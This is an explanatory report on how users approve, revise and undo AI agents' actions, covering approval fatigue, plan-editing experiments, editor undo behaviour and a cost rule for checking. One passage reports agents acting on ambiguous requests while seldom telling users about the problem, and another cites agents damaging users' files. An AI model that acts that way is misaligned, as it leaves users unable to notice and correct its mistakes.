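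*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) has the opposite bias, since it starts from damage that somebody reported. It found that weak user review contributed to the harm in 105 of 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports fall into both groups). These numbers don't measure how often file damage happens, but they suggest that when it does, there was often no prompt for the user to decline.

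### Why do people reject plans more often than single actions?

Anthropic attributes the low refusal rate for single actions partly to habit. People who see many similar warnings pay less attention to each one, which psychologists call habituation. For agents, the usual term is approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Perplexity, an AI search company, identify it as a core vulnerability.

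Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more for *Let the Agent Do It?*. A third of those who answered the questions on permissions said they had become less careful about requests over time, and 48% said they read requests carefully. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the agent kept asking for similar ones and "stopped caring". The paper warns that a long run of approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a preference, so software shouldn't treat it as permission to stop asking.

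Habituation during a session could explain why the share of dangerous commands that testers caught in Anthropic's experiment fell from 17% to 5%, but not why they missed about 83% even early on, before they had seen many prompts. Some may have already been in the habit of approving prompts at work. The fall may also overstate the effect of repetition, because testers who get through 50 prompts may be people who approve quickly anyway.

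Prompts for single actions also show people less information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval designs and finds that plans and diffs (displays of the lines an edit would change) carry the most information. The most common prompts in real products usually show one raw command, and even an expert may not be able to tell what it will do. For example, approving "python3 setup.py" runs whatever setup.py contains, which the prompt doesn't show. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, unsafe approvals fell as reviewers saw more, which directly supports this explanation.

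*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about how carefully they review an agent's code and the actions it proposes. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for everyone else was 67%, which is not reliably different. Developers who inspected diffs did look more closely at four types of risky action, including destructive commands and access to passwords. This may be because a diff gives them something concrete to check, or because people who read diffs are more careful in general.

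Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents. Hearing about incidents probably doesn't make people careless, but warning them about approval fatigue is not enough to prevent it.

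Frequent prompts are a problem even without habituation, because a fully alert person still has limited time. One decision on a plan can cover work that would otherwise need dozens of prompts. An interviewee in the study by Salerno and colleagues complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a faster tool. But fewer prompts don't necessarily lead to better decisions. Yan had a second group set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. They saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, yet they approved 66.8% of the unwanted actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided everything case by case. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because anyone who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts for it, so more permissive people answered the prompts that remained.

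Plans and commands also differ in their stakes and in what the user has to judge. A plan may misread the request, choose a clumsy method or take on too much. Developers told Wu and colleagues that these were their main reasons for intervening: 65% stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 54% because it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. If agents misunderstand people often and propose dangerous commands rarely, users will reject more plans than commands even if they read both with equal care.

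Rejecting a plan also disrupts little because nothing has run yet, whereas refusing a command mid-task interrupts work the user wants finished. After rejecting a plan, users often ask for a better one, so many of the 39% are probably revisions rather than outright refusals. Users who ask an agent to plan first have also already decided that they want to review something.

This difference between the questions probably explains most of the gap between 3% and 39%. Poor information and habit matter more when people approve dangerous commands. No study has separated these causes. Doing so would require showing the same people the same action both as a line in a plan and as a single prompt.

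None of these studies hid a dangerous step in a plan and counted how many people noticed, so the 39% does not show that people catch dangerous actions when they review plans. A developer might reject a plan because it uses the wrong database, then approve the corrected version without noticing that step seven deletes the backups.

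## How can a user revise a proposal before it runs?

A user who agrees with most of a proposal can revise it instead of declining it. Depending on the interface, they can change a single tool call, the steps of a plan, or parts of a marked-up document.

### Editing one action

In Glean's workplace assistant, pressing Allow on a Jira comment or a Salesforce record opens an editable preview, according to Glean's *Human-in-the-loop confirmations for write actions*. The user can correct the text or fields before the software saves them. Actions that create emails, documents or spreadsheets in Google's and Microsoft's apps have no such preview, so Allow runs them immediately. Someone used to editing Jira comments could easily press Allow on a meeting email, expecting to be able to fix the time first.

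Other systems let the user only approve or reject a proposed action. Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft that browses the web and runs code, offers this choice for actions that may be irreversible. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) report in *Magentic-UI* that four of the 12 people who tried the prototype wanted a third option.

CowPilot, a browser extension from Carnegie Mellon University, lets the user take over a step from the agent. It highlights the agent's next click or keystroke and runs it after five seconds unless the user rejects or pauses it. The user can then act on the page by hand and press Resume to return control. Huq, Wang and colleagues tested this on 27 web tasks in *CowPilot* (2025). The agent alone completed 48% of the tasks, people alone 89%, and the two together 95%, with the person performing about 15% of the steps. But the people were three of the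 paper's authors, who knew the system well.

CowPilot's five-second window may be long enough to stop a wrong click, but not to check an email. Volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment typically took about three times as long, even with the shortest prompt. CowPilot also runs the action if the user doesn't respond, which is risky when the user can't reverse it.

### Accepting part of a marked-up change

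Revise, a word processor with a built-in agent, shows the agent's edits as tracked changes. The user can accept or reject them individually or all together, and the document doesn't change until they accept. Revise's *Reviewing AI Changes* describes two details that could surprise a user. By default, the display shows the new wording without the text it replaces. Also, the Accept All button in the chat accepts only the built-in agent's changes, while the one in the Review tab accepts every pending suggestion in the document, including those from colleagues.

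Git, the standard program for tracking versions of code, similarly lets developers include some blocks of a change and leave out others.

Accepting only some parts of a proposal works well when the parts are independent. If an agent changes "Thursday" to "Friday" in three places in a memo and the user accepts only two, the memo contradicts itself. In code, accepting a call to a new function but rejecting the function itself breaks the program.

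### Editing the steps of a plan

Magentic-UI writes its plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the list directly or type a message asking for a change. Either way, the model produces an updated plan for review, and work begins only when the user presses Accept or types "accept". Seven of the 12 participants edited plans to add their own preferences. Three complained that the system hadn't incorporated their changes, which is a risk when even direct edits go through the model.

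Cocoa, a system for scientific researchers, puts the plan in the user's document as a bulleted list. The user can edit, add or delete steps, and assign each one to the agent or themselves. They can also run one step, correct its output (for example, by removing irrelevant papers) and revise the rest of the plan before continuing.

Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) had 16 researchers use both Cocoa and a chat interface with the same underlying agent. Participants edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed. They rated Cocoa easier to steer, with a median of 4 out of 5 against 3 for chat. Ratings for ease of use and usefulness did not differ significantly, so the extra control didn't clearly produce better results.

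Some designers treat frequent edits as a sign of trouble. Yocco's *Designing For Agentic AI* recommends a plan preview with three buttons, "Proceed with this Plan", "Edit Plan" and "Handle it Myself", and suggests that users should accept more than 85% of plans without an edit. That target may be hard to meet in coding, since Claude Code users reject 39% of plans. The acceptance rate is also a poor measure by itself, because users who don't read the plans will accept nearly all of them.

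### What runs must match what the user approved

Every edit creates a new version of the proposal, and the software must run exactly the version that the user last approved. Suppose the user opens the meeting email, changes "2 p.m." to "3 p.m." and presses Send. If the software puts the new time into the saved tool call and runs it, the six attendees receive the text the user saw. If it has the model rewrite the call, the new email might have the right time but a different list of recipients. The user hasn't approved that list, so the software should show the new version and get the user's approval before sending the email.

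Software can enforce this by saving the exact inputs when the user approves and comparing them with the inputs it is about to run. If they differ, the approval no longer applies. Vercel's signed approval requests provide this kind of protection.

Magentic-UI requires approval for a new plan even when the user requested the change, and three of the 12 study participants found this excessive. A second approval is unnecessary if the software applies the user's edits exactly as typed, because the user has already seen the final version. If the model has rewritten anything, the user does need to approve the new version, and highlighting every difference from the previous one would make that review much quicker.

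### The agent must know about the edit

Suppose the agent proposes moving a meeting to Friday at 2 p.m., and the user changes the time to 3 p.m. in the preview. The software updates the calendar correctly but returns only "Event updated" to the agent, whose context still contains the original tool call with the 2 p.m. time. When the agent then emails the six attendees, it tells them to come at 2 p.m., an hour too early.

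The software should tell the agent what ran and explain how it differs from the proposal: "The meeting is now on Friday at 3 p.m. The user changed the time from 2 p.m." Without the second sentence, the agent might take the new time for a mistake and change it back.

CowPilot records what users do after they take over from the agent. A language model removes irrelevant clicks and converts the rest into the format of the agent's actions. The software then adds them to the action history that the agent reads when it resumes. If the user has already opened the right forum, for example, the agent doesn't look for it again.

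If the agent drafted an email at the same time as a calendar change and the user then edits the time of that change, the email awaiting approval still has the old time. Besides telling the agent about the edit, the software has to withdraw the draft and ask for a new one, or at least warn the user that the two times no longer match.

Similarly, if an edit to a plan means that later steps no longer make sense, Cocoa removes them and fills in new ones. This happened 14 times in the lab study. Some participants would have liked to keep the old steps because those steps' outputs were still useful.

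### The Plan-Then-Execute study

The largest of these experiments suggests that people often fail to improve plans when they revise them. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) analyzed results from 248 people recruited through Prolific, an online research platform. Each person used an assistant based on GPT-3.5-turbo for six simulated everyday tasks and earned a small bonus for each high-quality plan and each correct result.

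He, Demartini and Gadiraju chose three tasks with flawed plans and three with correct ones. They divided participants into four groups of 60 to 64:

- **Neither stage**: the assistant planned and acted automatically.
- **Planning only**: participants could edit, add, delete or split steps before the assistant carried out the plan automatically.
- **Execution only**: participants could not change the plan, but they reviewed each action and could approve it, comment on it or replace it.
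- **Both stages**: participants could edit the plan and then review each action.

The researchers scored each plan from 1 to 5 and checked whether the final result was correct. The table gives two scores for edited plans, first for the planning-only group and then for the group involved in both stages.

| Task | Original plan score | Score after user edits | Correct: neither stage | Correct: planning only | Correct: execution only | Correct: both stages |
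|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2.0 | 2.3, 2.4 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | 3.0 | 2.9, 2.9 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7, 2.9 | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Alarms | 5.0 | 4.3, 4.8 | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Flights | 5.0 | 4.6, 4.8 | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.7, 4.6 | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6, 3.7 | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

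User edits helped with the currency exchange. The original plan put two transactions into one step, but the assistant could perform only one action per step, so the second transaction never happened. Splitting the step fixed this. Even so, nearly nine in ten people who could edit the plan ended with a wrong result. People who reviewed only the execution had no way to add the missing step, and all of them failed.

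Edits made all three correct plans worse on average. The effect was largest for the alarms, where the share of correct results fell from 95% to 75% when people edited the plan and the assistant then ran it automatically. One likely reason is that people removed details the assistant needed. Participants used the delete button 394 times, more than the add and split buttons combined. Deleting a step also deleted everything nested under it. Some participants complained that the plans were too detailed, and some asked for an undo command in the plan editor.

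Reviewing each action as the assistant carried out the plan helped people most with the trip to Japan. The plan was correct, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who reviewed each action could correct that choice, though more than three-quarters of them still got a wrong result.

Taking part in planning or execution didn't make people better at judging which plans to trust. He, Demartini and Gadiraju counted a judgment as correct if someone trusted a high-quality plan or distrusted a flawed one, and all four groups were right about half the time. Most people trusted the plans. In the groups that couldn't edit them, only 3% to 21% distrusted a flawed plan, depending on the task. Participants who took part in either stage also reported a higher mental workload and less confidence in that stage.

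*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a design guide, uses this study to recommend automatic planning with user involvement in execution for many critical systems. The guide is right that user involvement in planning can introduce errors, but the study's results don't favor this combination overall. The group using it got 53% of tasks right on average, compared with 54% for no user involvement and 56% for involvement in both stages, and these differences were not significant.

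Correct plans also didn't always lead to correct actions. Of the 717 cases where the plan got the top score, 235 still ended in a wrong result, mostly because the assistant filled in the wrong inputs or failed to produce a valid action. Approving a plan therefore doesn't replace checking important tool calls.

The study used a model that is weak by current standards, and its rule of one action per step caused mistakes that a newer agent might avoid. Users may still tend to trust a plausible plan, since that depends less on the model. But people dealing with their own money and travel would probably read more carefully than participants in a simulation.

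Later experiments with somewhat better models don't settle whether revising plans helps. Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI, running on GPT-4o, with a second language model simulating the user. This simulated user, which had notes on how to solve each task, raised the success rate on 162 questions from 30.3% to 51.9%. It could comment on the plan, but it could also help when the agent was stuck and supply a final answer if the agent had none, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from revising the plan.

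### Editing directly or sending a comment

Users who edit a proposal directly have to do the work themselves, but they know exactly what has changed. Commenting leaves the work to the model, which may misunderstand the request or change something else. In the execution stage of the Plan-Then-Execute study, participants specified an action by hand 445 times and sent 254 comments, 163 of them after the action had run.

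*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim et al., 2026) compares commenting on a plan with editing it directly. In the study, 13 people at an industry research lab repaired faulty plans written by GPT-4o. In the basic version of the interface, they rated direct edits 6.4 out of 7 for matching their intent, and comments 5.6. They also rated direct edits as slightly more mental effort, at 4.4 compared with 4.0 for comments. The pattern was the same in a more advanced version, but the sample is too small to put much weight on the exact differences.

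Participants combined the methods, often using a comment for a broad change and then fixing details by hand. Nobody chose manual editing as their favorite method, but participants relied on it when they needed precision. The advanced version also let them comment on selected steps or have the model merge and split steps, but they got 64% of tasks right with it, compared with 71% with the basic version. They also checked results less carefully as they got tired.

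He, Kim and colleagues also measured whether a new proposal introduces new mistakes. They damaged correct plans in known ways to create 1,150 faulty ones, then gave the model a comment describing each repair. When the model rewrote the whole plan, it left between 97.3% and 100% of the unrelated steps unchanged, depending on the type of repair. Some of the changes to unrelated steps may have been harmless, but changing a recipient or a deletion could matter a great deal.

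Letting the model rewrite only the selected steps prevents this, because the software keeps the others as they were. However, the rewritten steps may no longer fit the rest of the plan. On a set of math problems, 84% of plans that the model rewrote in full gave the right answer, compared with 54.5% when it received and rewrote only the selected steps. For repairs that added a step, the figures were 86% and 12.8%. Giving the model the whole plan but letting it change only part of the plan raised the average from 54.5% to 65.7%.

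When an agent revises a proposal in response to a user's comment, the interface should mark every change, including changes the user didn't request. A developer who asked for a different database would then be more likely to notice a new step that deletes the backups.

If a drafted meeting email gives the wrong time, typing "3 p.m." over it is quicker and safer than describing the correction. A comment such as "make this friendlier" works better for changing the tone, though the user should check that the new draft still gives the right time.

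## Is it better to revise a proposal or to rely on undo?

A user can correct an agent's mistake before the action runs or afterwards. Correcting it beforehand means checking every proposal, including the many that are fine. Relying on undo saves that effort, but it works only if the user notices the mistake in time and the software can still reverse its effects. Undo is often enough when an agent edits a private file, but rarely when it emails a client.

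### What "undo" means before anything has run

A proposed action has no outside effects to undo until the user approves it, so an Undo button in an approval prompt can only discard the proposal or reverse the user's last edit to it. If the user changes "2 p.m." to "3 p.m." in a draft email and then presses Undo, the draft goes back to "2 p.m." and no email is sent.

Some code editors are an exception, because they apply the agent's edits first and let the user review them afterwards. VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, marks its Copilot agent's edits as pending and shows Keep and Undo buttons beside them. According to VS Code's *Review and revert agent changes*, the editor has already saved these pending edits to disk, so a developer who runs the program runs the new code. Keep clears the pending mark and leaves the file as it is. Undo reverses the completed edit by restoring the earlier text,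 but it doesn't rewind the conversation.

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether an agent's changes are saved before the developer accepts them. An older VS Code tutorial, *Reviewing and controlling agent changes*, says they "are not saved until you explicitly accept them". A developer who believed this might run a test before pressing Keep, expecting to test the old code, and get a result for the new code instead.

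Cursor, a competing editor, also applies edits before the user approves them. SpaceX renamed it Grok Build on November 30, 2026, and kept many of its features, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). By default, agents can modify most files in a project without approval, and the changes save immediately, according to Cursor's *Agent Security*. In the forum thread *Why does Cursor apply diffs immediately before the user accepts them?*, a user noticed that a rebuilt app already included new changes while the screen still offered Keep and Undo. The user had assumed that edits were tentative until somebody pressed one of the buttons.

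Changing this behavior can be confusing too. In *Bring back per-change Apply + inline diff review*, a paying customer asked Cursor to separate pending edits clearly from edits already on disk. One suggestion was to turn off the Auto-Run setting so that the agent would ask before applying changes. But a reply to Akrm_Al-Hakimi in *Cursor keeps forcing auto-accept when in agent mode* explains that Auto-Run covers only terminal commands and calls to connected outside tools, and that the agent writes file edits directly. Another suggestion, Cursor's plan mode, does let a user revise first, because the agent writes a plan before changing any files.

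"Keep" and "Undo" are better labels than "Accept" and "Reject" for edits that are already in the file. In *Purpose of accept/reject in editor view*, ivan_terrible, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity, asked how accepting a change differs from ignoring it, since the changes seemed to be in the files either way.

The order of saving and review matters most when saving a file has effects elsewhere. Cursor warns that if a developer's program reloads automatically, the agent's changes might run before anyone has reviewed them. Suppose the agent edits a script that emails customers, and the script restarts automatically. Undo would restore the script but not recall the emails. For files like this, VS Code can be set to ask for confirmation before saving a change. Its sample configuration does this for files named ".env", which often hold passwords.

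### Raskin's case against warnings

In *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo* (List Apart, 2007), the interface designer Aza Raskin argued that software should offer undo instead of warnings because people click through warnings out of habit. Someone who has clicked "Okay" countless times in response to "Are you sure you want to quit?" will click it again when they have unsaved work, and realize the mistake only afterward, because closing the window and clicking the button have become a single movement. Aza's father, Jef Raskin, had made a similar point in a book on interface design. Salon (2000) summarized it with the example of people who routinely click "OK" when a computer asks whether to empty the trash.

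Aza Raskin argues that making a warning more prominent doesn't help, because people only hurry to dismiss it. Forcing them to think doesn't reliably help either. The game Guild Wars makes players type a character's name before deleting it, but this can make them focus on the typing instead of whether they want to delete the character. Raskin therefore recommends replacing the warning with a way to undo the action. His model was Gmail, which moved a deleted message to the trash at once, showed an Undo link, and kept the message in the trash for anyone who changed their mind later.

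Raskin supports this argument with examples rather than measurements, but later evidence fits it. In Anthropic's experiment, for instance, testers caught fewer dangerous commands as they answered more prompts.

The argument is weaker for actions that affect other people. Raskin's rule is about people deleting their own work, where the software can keep a copy and nobody else needs to know. Readers of the article soon raised harder cases, such as undo in shared documents. One reader objected to delaying every email so that senders could take it back, because people use email for urgent business. Undo also doesn't help once a client has acted on a mistaken email. *Can You Undo It?* similarly concludes that having an undo command is "an insufficient justification for autonomy".

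Users may also take longer to notice an agent's mistakes than their own. Another reader defended Raskin by pointing out that people who destroy their own work almost always realize it within a second or two. That is plausible for a slip of the hand, since the person knows what they meant to do and sees something else happen. But a user who lets an agent edit twenty files may not know what they should look like, and could discover a mistake a week later or not at all.

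### A rule for deciding when to check

A simple calculation makes the two positions easier to compare. The rule below measures every drawback in seconds of somebody's time. It is an illustration, not a published model, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose the agent acts without a check and makes a mistake. The expected cost of that mistake is

U = d(u + r) + (1 − d)H

Here d is the chance that the user notices in time to undo the action, u is the effort of undoing it, and r is the harm that remains after the undo. H is the harm from an error that the user doesn't notice in time.

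A check costs c whether or not there is anything wrong. Let p be the chance that the proposal contains an error and q the chance that the check catches it. Revising a faulty proposal costs e. Without a check, the expected cost is pU. With one, it is c + p[qe + (1 − q)U], because the user pays for revision when the check works and for the full mistake when it doesn't. Comparing the two shows that checking pays when

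c < pq(U − e)

Suppose one proposal in 20 is wrong (p = 0.05). A check takes 10 seconds (c = 10) and catches 80% of errors (q = 0.8). Revising takes 30 seconds (e = 30), undoing takes 20 (u = 20), and the user notices 90% of mistakes in time (d = 0.9).

| | Edit to a private file | Email to a client |
|---|---|---|
| Harm left after undo, r | 0 | 3,600 |
| Cost of an unnoticed error, H | 600 | 3,600 |
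| Expected cost of a mistake, U | 78 | 3,618 |
| Expected saving from a check, pq(U − e) | 1.9 | 143.5 |
| Cost of a check, c | 10 | 10 |
| Better choice | Rely on undo | Check first |

In the private case, the user would spend 10 seconds to save about two seconds. For the email, the same 10 seconds save more than two minutes on average. Noticing the mistake afterwards doesn't reduce the harm in this example, because r is as large as H.

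Neither result depends on the exact error rate. With the other values unchanged, checking the private edit would be worthwhile only if more than about 26% of the agent's edits were wrong, whereas an error rate of one in 280 would be enough to justify checking the email.

For the private edit, the better choice depends much more on whether the user notices. If d falls below about 55%, checking is better there too. This could easily happen when an agent works overnight or changes files that the user seldom opens. So undo suits a private file only if somebody will look at it soon.

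An undo window for email is less helpful than it might seem. Even if catching the message within Gmail's 30 seconds removed all the harm (r = 0), undo would be the better choice only if the user noticed at least 93% of mistakes in that time. To notice that many, the user would effectively have to check the email anyway, and do it within 30 seconds.

Under this rule, Raskin could be right even about the email, because checking it isn't worthwhile if q is below about 5.6%. Anthropic's testers caught roughly 5% of dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts. The figures aren't directly comparable, since an email in plain language is easier to judge than a shell command, but a check that people answer by habit may not be worth the few seconds it takes.

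This suggests using both approaches. Each unnecessary prompt takes 10 seconds and may also lower q for later prompts. If an interface lets private, reversible edits run without a prompt, users may have more attention left for the email. The calculation above treats each prompt separately, so it slightly understates the case for removing unnecessary ones.

It also leaves out other factors. The value of u covers only restoring the old state, but the user usually still wants a correct version. If making one takes another 30 seconds, the saving from checking the private edit rises from 1.9 seconds to 3.0, which doesn't change the answer. Users also sometimes refuse actions that were fine, so c alone understates the burden of checking. And some harms, such as the loss of a customer database, can't sensibly be converted into seconds.

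Having undo available may change how carefully people and agents behave. In *Just Undo It* (2024), people who built things together in virtual reality used undo whenever they had it. They were less frustrated and more willing to take risks, but they did not consistently perform better. Taking risks is reasonable when a failed experiment does no harm, but with an agent it might mean approving a large change without reading it.

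*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) found something similar in agents. The tests included requests where acting might be a mistake, for example because a second record also matched the request. Agents acted more often when the action was reversible, and they seldom mentioned the problem. In one version, 12 agents acted, and 11 of them told the user about the problem in at most half of the runs in which they acted. This would lower d just when the user is relying on undo. Undo would be considerably more useful if the agent reported, "I found two matching records and changed the newer one."

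### When should users check a long task?

In a long task, a mistake at one step can spoil later steps, so the timing of a check also matters. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people supervise three real agents on five tasks, including travel booking, invoice processing and the cooking game Overcooked. For most of the tasks, participants saw the result only at the end, which seven of the eight disliked. One complained that the agent had wasted time producing something far from what they wanted, when stopping earlier would have let them explain.

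Participants mostly handled errors in the same way:

1. **Confirm**: they compared the final result with what they had asked for.
2. **Diagnose**: if it looked wrong, they went through the steps from the beginning to find the first error.
3. **Correct**: they told the agent how to fix that step.
4. **Redo**: the agent ran the task again from there.

There were exceptions. Two document-processing trials ended with the participant downloading the file and fixing a minor error by hand. In 5 of the 40 trials, participants failed to identify an error. Some of them had seen the agent carry on after its first mistake and expected it to correct itself.

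Zhou and colleagues then built a model that decides when to ask the user for a check so that the whole task takes as little time as possible. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. In simplified notation, the expected time to finish is

T(i, j) = C + P₀B(j) + Σ P(m)[D(m) + F + R(m) + B(m − 1)]

C is the time the user needs to confirm the result at step j. P₀ is the chance that every step since i is correct, and B(j) is the shortest expected time to finish from step j. The sum covers each step m where the first error might be, and P(m) is the probability that it is there. For each m, the model adds the time to inspect the steps up to m, explain the fix, and rerun steps m to j, plus the shortest expected time to finish from step m − 1, the last step known to be correct. A program works backwards from the final step, where there is always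 a check, and finds the best next check for every starting point.

Early checks can reduce the work an agent has to redo. Suppose a shopping task has eight steps of 20 seconds each, and the agent makes a mistake at step 2. If the user checks only at the end, the agent has to rerun seven steps, which takes 140 seconds. If the user checks after step 4, the agent has to rerun three steps, which takes 60 seconds. But if the mistake comes at step 7, the check after step 4 finds nothing and only adds time.

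The program spaces checks unevenly. In one five-step example, the agent gets the second step right 70% of the time and each later step right 85% or 90% of the time. A user who has verified step 1 checks again after steps 2, 3 and 5.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played Overcooked. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with a check only at the end and once with the model's intermediate checks. With the intermediate checks, the average time fell 13.54%, from 264.7 seconds to 228.9. It fell 17% for shopping, 7% for image editing and 16% for Overcooked. People spent more time on checks but less on finding errors and waiting for reruns. Each check took 38% less time because there were fewer steps to consider.

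Almost all of the time saved by intermediate checks came from catching early errors. The checks cut the total time by about 29% for early errors and about 2% for errors in the middle, but added 4.5% for late errors. Even so, 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred intermediate checks. Some said that checking only at the end left them confused about which step to look at.

The time saving probably doesn't carry over to more reliable agents. Zhou and colleagues chose accuracy rates between 87.5% and 93% per step, at which an agent would finish a task without an error only about a third of the time. The main comparison also seems to include only tasks with an error, since each participant's single error-free trial had no matching trial to compare it with. When the agent makes no mistakes, extra checks can only add time. The model accounts for this by scheduling fewer checks as accuracy rises.

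The model also assumes that users who check a wrong result always recognize that it is wrong, although people in the first study sometimes didn't. It measures only time, so an email to the wrong client counts the same as a wrong item in a shopping cart if both take equally long to redo. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions include money and risk, and require a check before high-stakes actions regardless of the agent's accuracy.

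### No direct comparison of revision and undo

The experiment by Zhou and colleagues compares early checks with late ones, not revision with undo. In both conditions, participants checked steps the agent had already taken, rather than changing proposals before they ran, and the agent then redid the faulty steps.

No published experiment appears to directly compare revising an agent's proposals with undoing its actions. Existing studies cover parts of the question. Yan measured how well people refuse unwanted actions, but not how well they would have reversed them. *Just Undo It* tested undo without an AI agent or a chance to revise proposals. He, Demartini and Gadiraju let people edit plans but did not offer undo as an alternative, and found that the edits often made good plans worse.

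A direct test could give two groups the same faulty actions. One group would see each action beforehand and could edit it, while the other would see the result and could reverse it. The researchers would need to measure the time taken and count the mistakes each group missed. They would also need to include actions that outsiders see, because a test with only private files would overstate the benefit of undo. Sessions would need to be long enough for people to start approving by habit. The test would provide realistic values for d and q, which the cost rule has to assume.

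### Changing the request halfway through

Users sometimes change their minds after the agent has done what they asked. Suppose the agent has moved the client meeting to Friday, emailed the six attendees and ordered lunch, and the user writes, "Make it Monday instead." The user is asking for a revision, but some of the completed steps are now wrong, so the agent has to undo or compensate for them as well as change the rest of the plan.

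Zhai and colleagues analyze this situation in *Revisable by Design*. They divide actions into four classes:

- **Idempotent** actions, as they use the term, leave the outside world unchanged, such as reading a file.
- **Reversible** actions have an exact inverse, such as creating a file that the agent can delete again.
- **Compensable** actions have no exact inverse, but a further action can make the result acceptable, such as sending a correction after an email.
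- **Irreversible** actions have no workable remedy, such as deleting the only copy of some data.

How hard it is to make a late change therefore depends on what the agent has already done. If it has only read files and created drafts, the user can easily change almost anything. If it has sent an email that conflicts with the new request, somebody has to send another one, however capable the model is. Zhai and colleagues conclude that an agent's flexibility "is bounded by its reversibility". An agent should put off emails and payments until late in a task, when the user has had more time to reconsider.

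Their method for handling a change, the Revision Absorber, looks for the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request and keeps everything before it. It then reverses or compensates for that action and everything after it as far as possible, and makes a new plan. In the meeting example, the first such conflict is the email, so the software would send a correction and cancel the lunch. The calendar change was reversible and came before the email, so the entry would still be on Friday and the new plan would have to move it to Monday.

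Zhai and colleagues prove that returning to this point takes the least work, provided that going further back never takes less work. But they compare only different points to return to, not the option of reversing the wrong steps and leaving later ones alone. If the agent had also sent the client an unrelated invoice after the meeting email, an agent using this method would try to retract the invoice too. The US&R scheme from the 1980s avoided this kind of waste by letting people skip one bad command and replay the others.

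The researchers tested the method on simulated planning, travel and publishing tasks, with DeepSeek-V3 as the main model. Each change contradicted a compensable action the agent had already taken. A second model scored the final results from 1 to 5.

| Response to the change | Average quality | Completed steps discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Know about the change from the start | 3.79 | 0 |
| Return to the earliest conflict (Revision Absorber) | 3.07 | 0.78 |
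| Reverse everything and start again | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Add the new instruction and carry on | 2.78 | 0 |
| Ignore the change | 1.99 | 0 |

Returning to the earliest conflict worked about as well as starting again and discarded far fewer steps. However, it used more tokens (the units of text a model processes), about 137,000 per run compared with 117,000 for a full restart.

Results were clearly better when the agent knew about the change from the start than when it repaired the work later, whatever the repair method. This is the closest the experiment comes to comparing revision with undo, and it favors getting the request right first. But no people took part, and the best case assumes that users know at the start what they will want later. People often discover what they want by watching the agent work.

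How much the undoing helped depended on the change. When the user added a requirement, simply carrying on scored about the same as the Revision Absorber (3.63 against 3.60). When the user narrowed the request, carrying on scored lower (1.92 against 2.72). An agent can invite one more person by sending another invitation, but if it is told to keep the meeting secret, it has to deal with the invitations it has already sent.

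Existing coding tools offer simpler versions of this. In some VS Code sessions, a user can edit an earlier request. The editor then reverts the file changes from that request and all later ones, and sends the new wording to the agent. The user sees this as a revision, although the software implements it as an undo followed by a rerun. Like a full restart from the edited request, it also discards good work from later requests.

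Users can also send a correction while the agent is working, but they need to know when the agent will read it. VS Code offers "Steer with message", which the agent reads after its current tool call, and "Add to queue", which holds the message until the agent finishes its response. In Cursor, pressing Enter queues the message, and a different shortcut sends it immediately. If an email and calendar agent also queued messages on Enter, a user who typed "Make it Monday instead" and pressed Enter might find that the agent had told all six people about Friday before it read the correction.

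## How does undo work after an agent has acted?

Software can undo an agent's action by restoring a saved copy, running an operation that reverses the change, or taking further steps to make up for it. It can also delay the action for a while, so that it can be cancelled before anything changes. Each method depends on information the software has to save at the time.

### What the software has to save

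With checkpoints, the software copies files before the agent changes them and writes the copies back to undo the changes. The method is the same whatever the change was, so it works as well for a botched rewrite of twenty files as for a one-word edit. But writing back an old copy also removes good changes made since. For instance, restoring the whole calendar entry for the client meeting would also delete an agenda the user had added later. A file the agent created has no earlier copy, so Claude Code deletes it when rewinding, according to Anthropic.

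An inverse operation reverses only the agent's change. For example, it sets the date back to Thursday and leaves the agenda alone. To undo an update, the software has to read the old value before the agent overwrites it. To undo a deletion, it needs a full copy of the item. To undo the creation of an item, it needs the ID that the service assigns, which doesn't exist until the action has run.

Cloudflare's tutorial *Human-in-the-loop knowledge base updates* shows developers how to build an agent that saves documents to a searchable collection. After the user approves a save, the software uploads the document and keeps the ID that the upload returns. If the user later rolls back the save, a function called "revert" deletes the document with that ID. People can find the document within seconds of the save, so somebody may have used it before the rollback.

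Compensation in reverse order comes from database research. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, trace its use in agents to the saga, a method that Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem published in 1987. A saga splits a long job into steps, T₁ to Tₙ, and pairs them with compensating steps, C₁, C₂ and so on. If the job fails after step j, the whole sequence is

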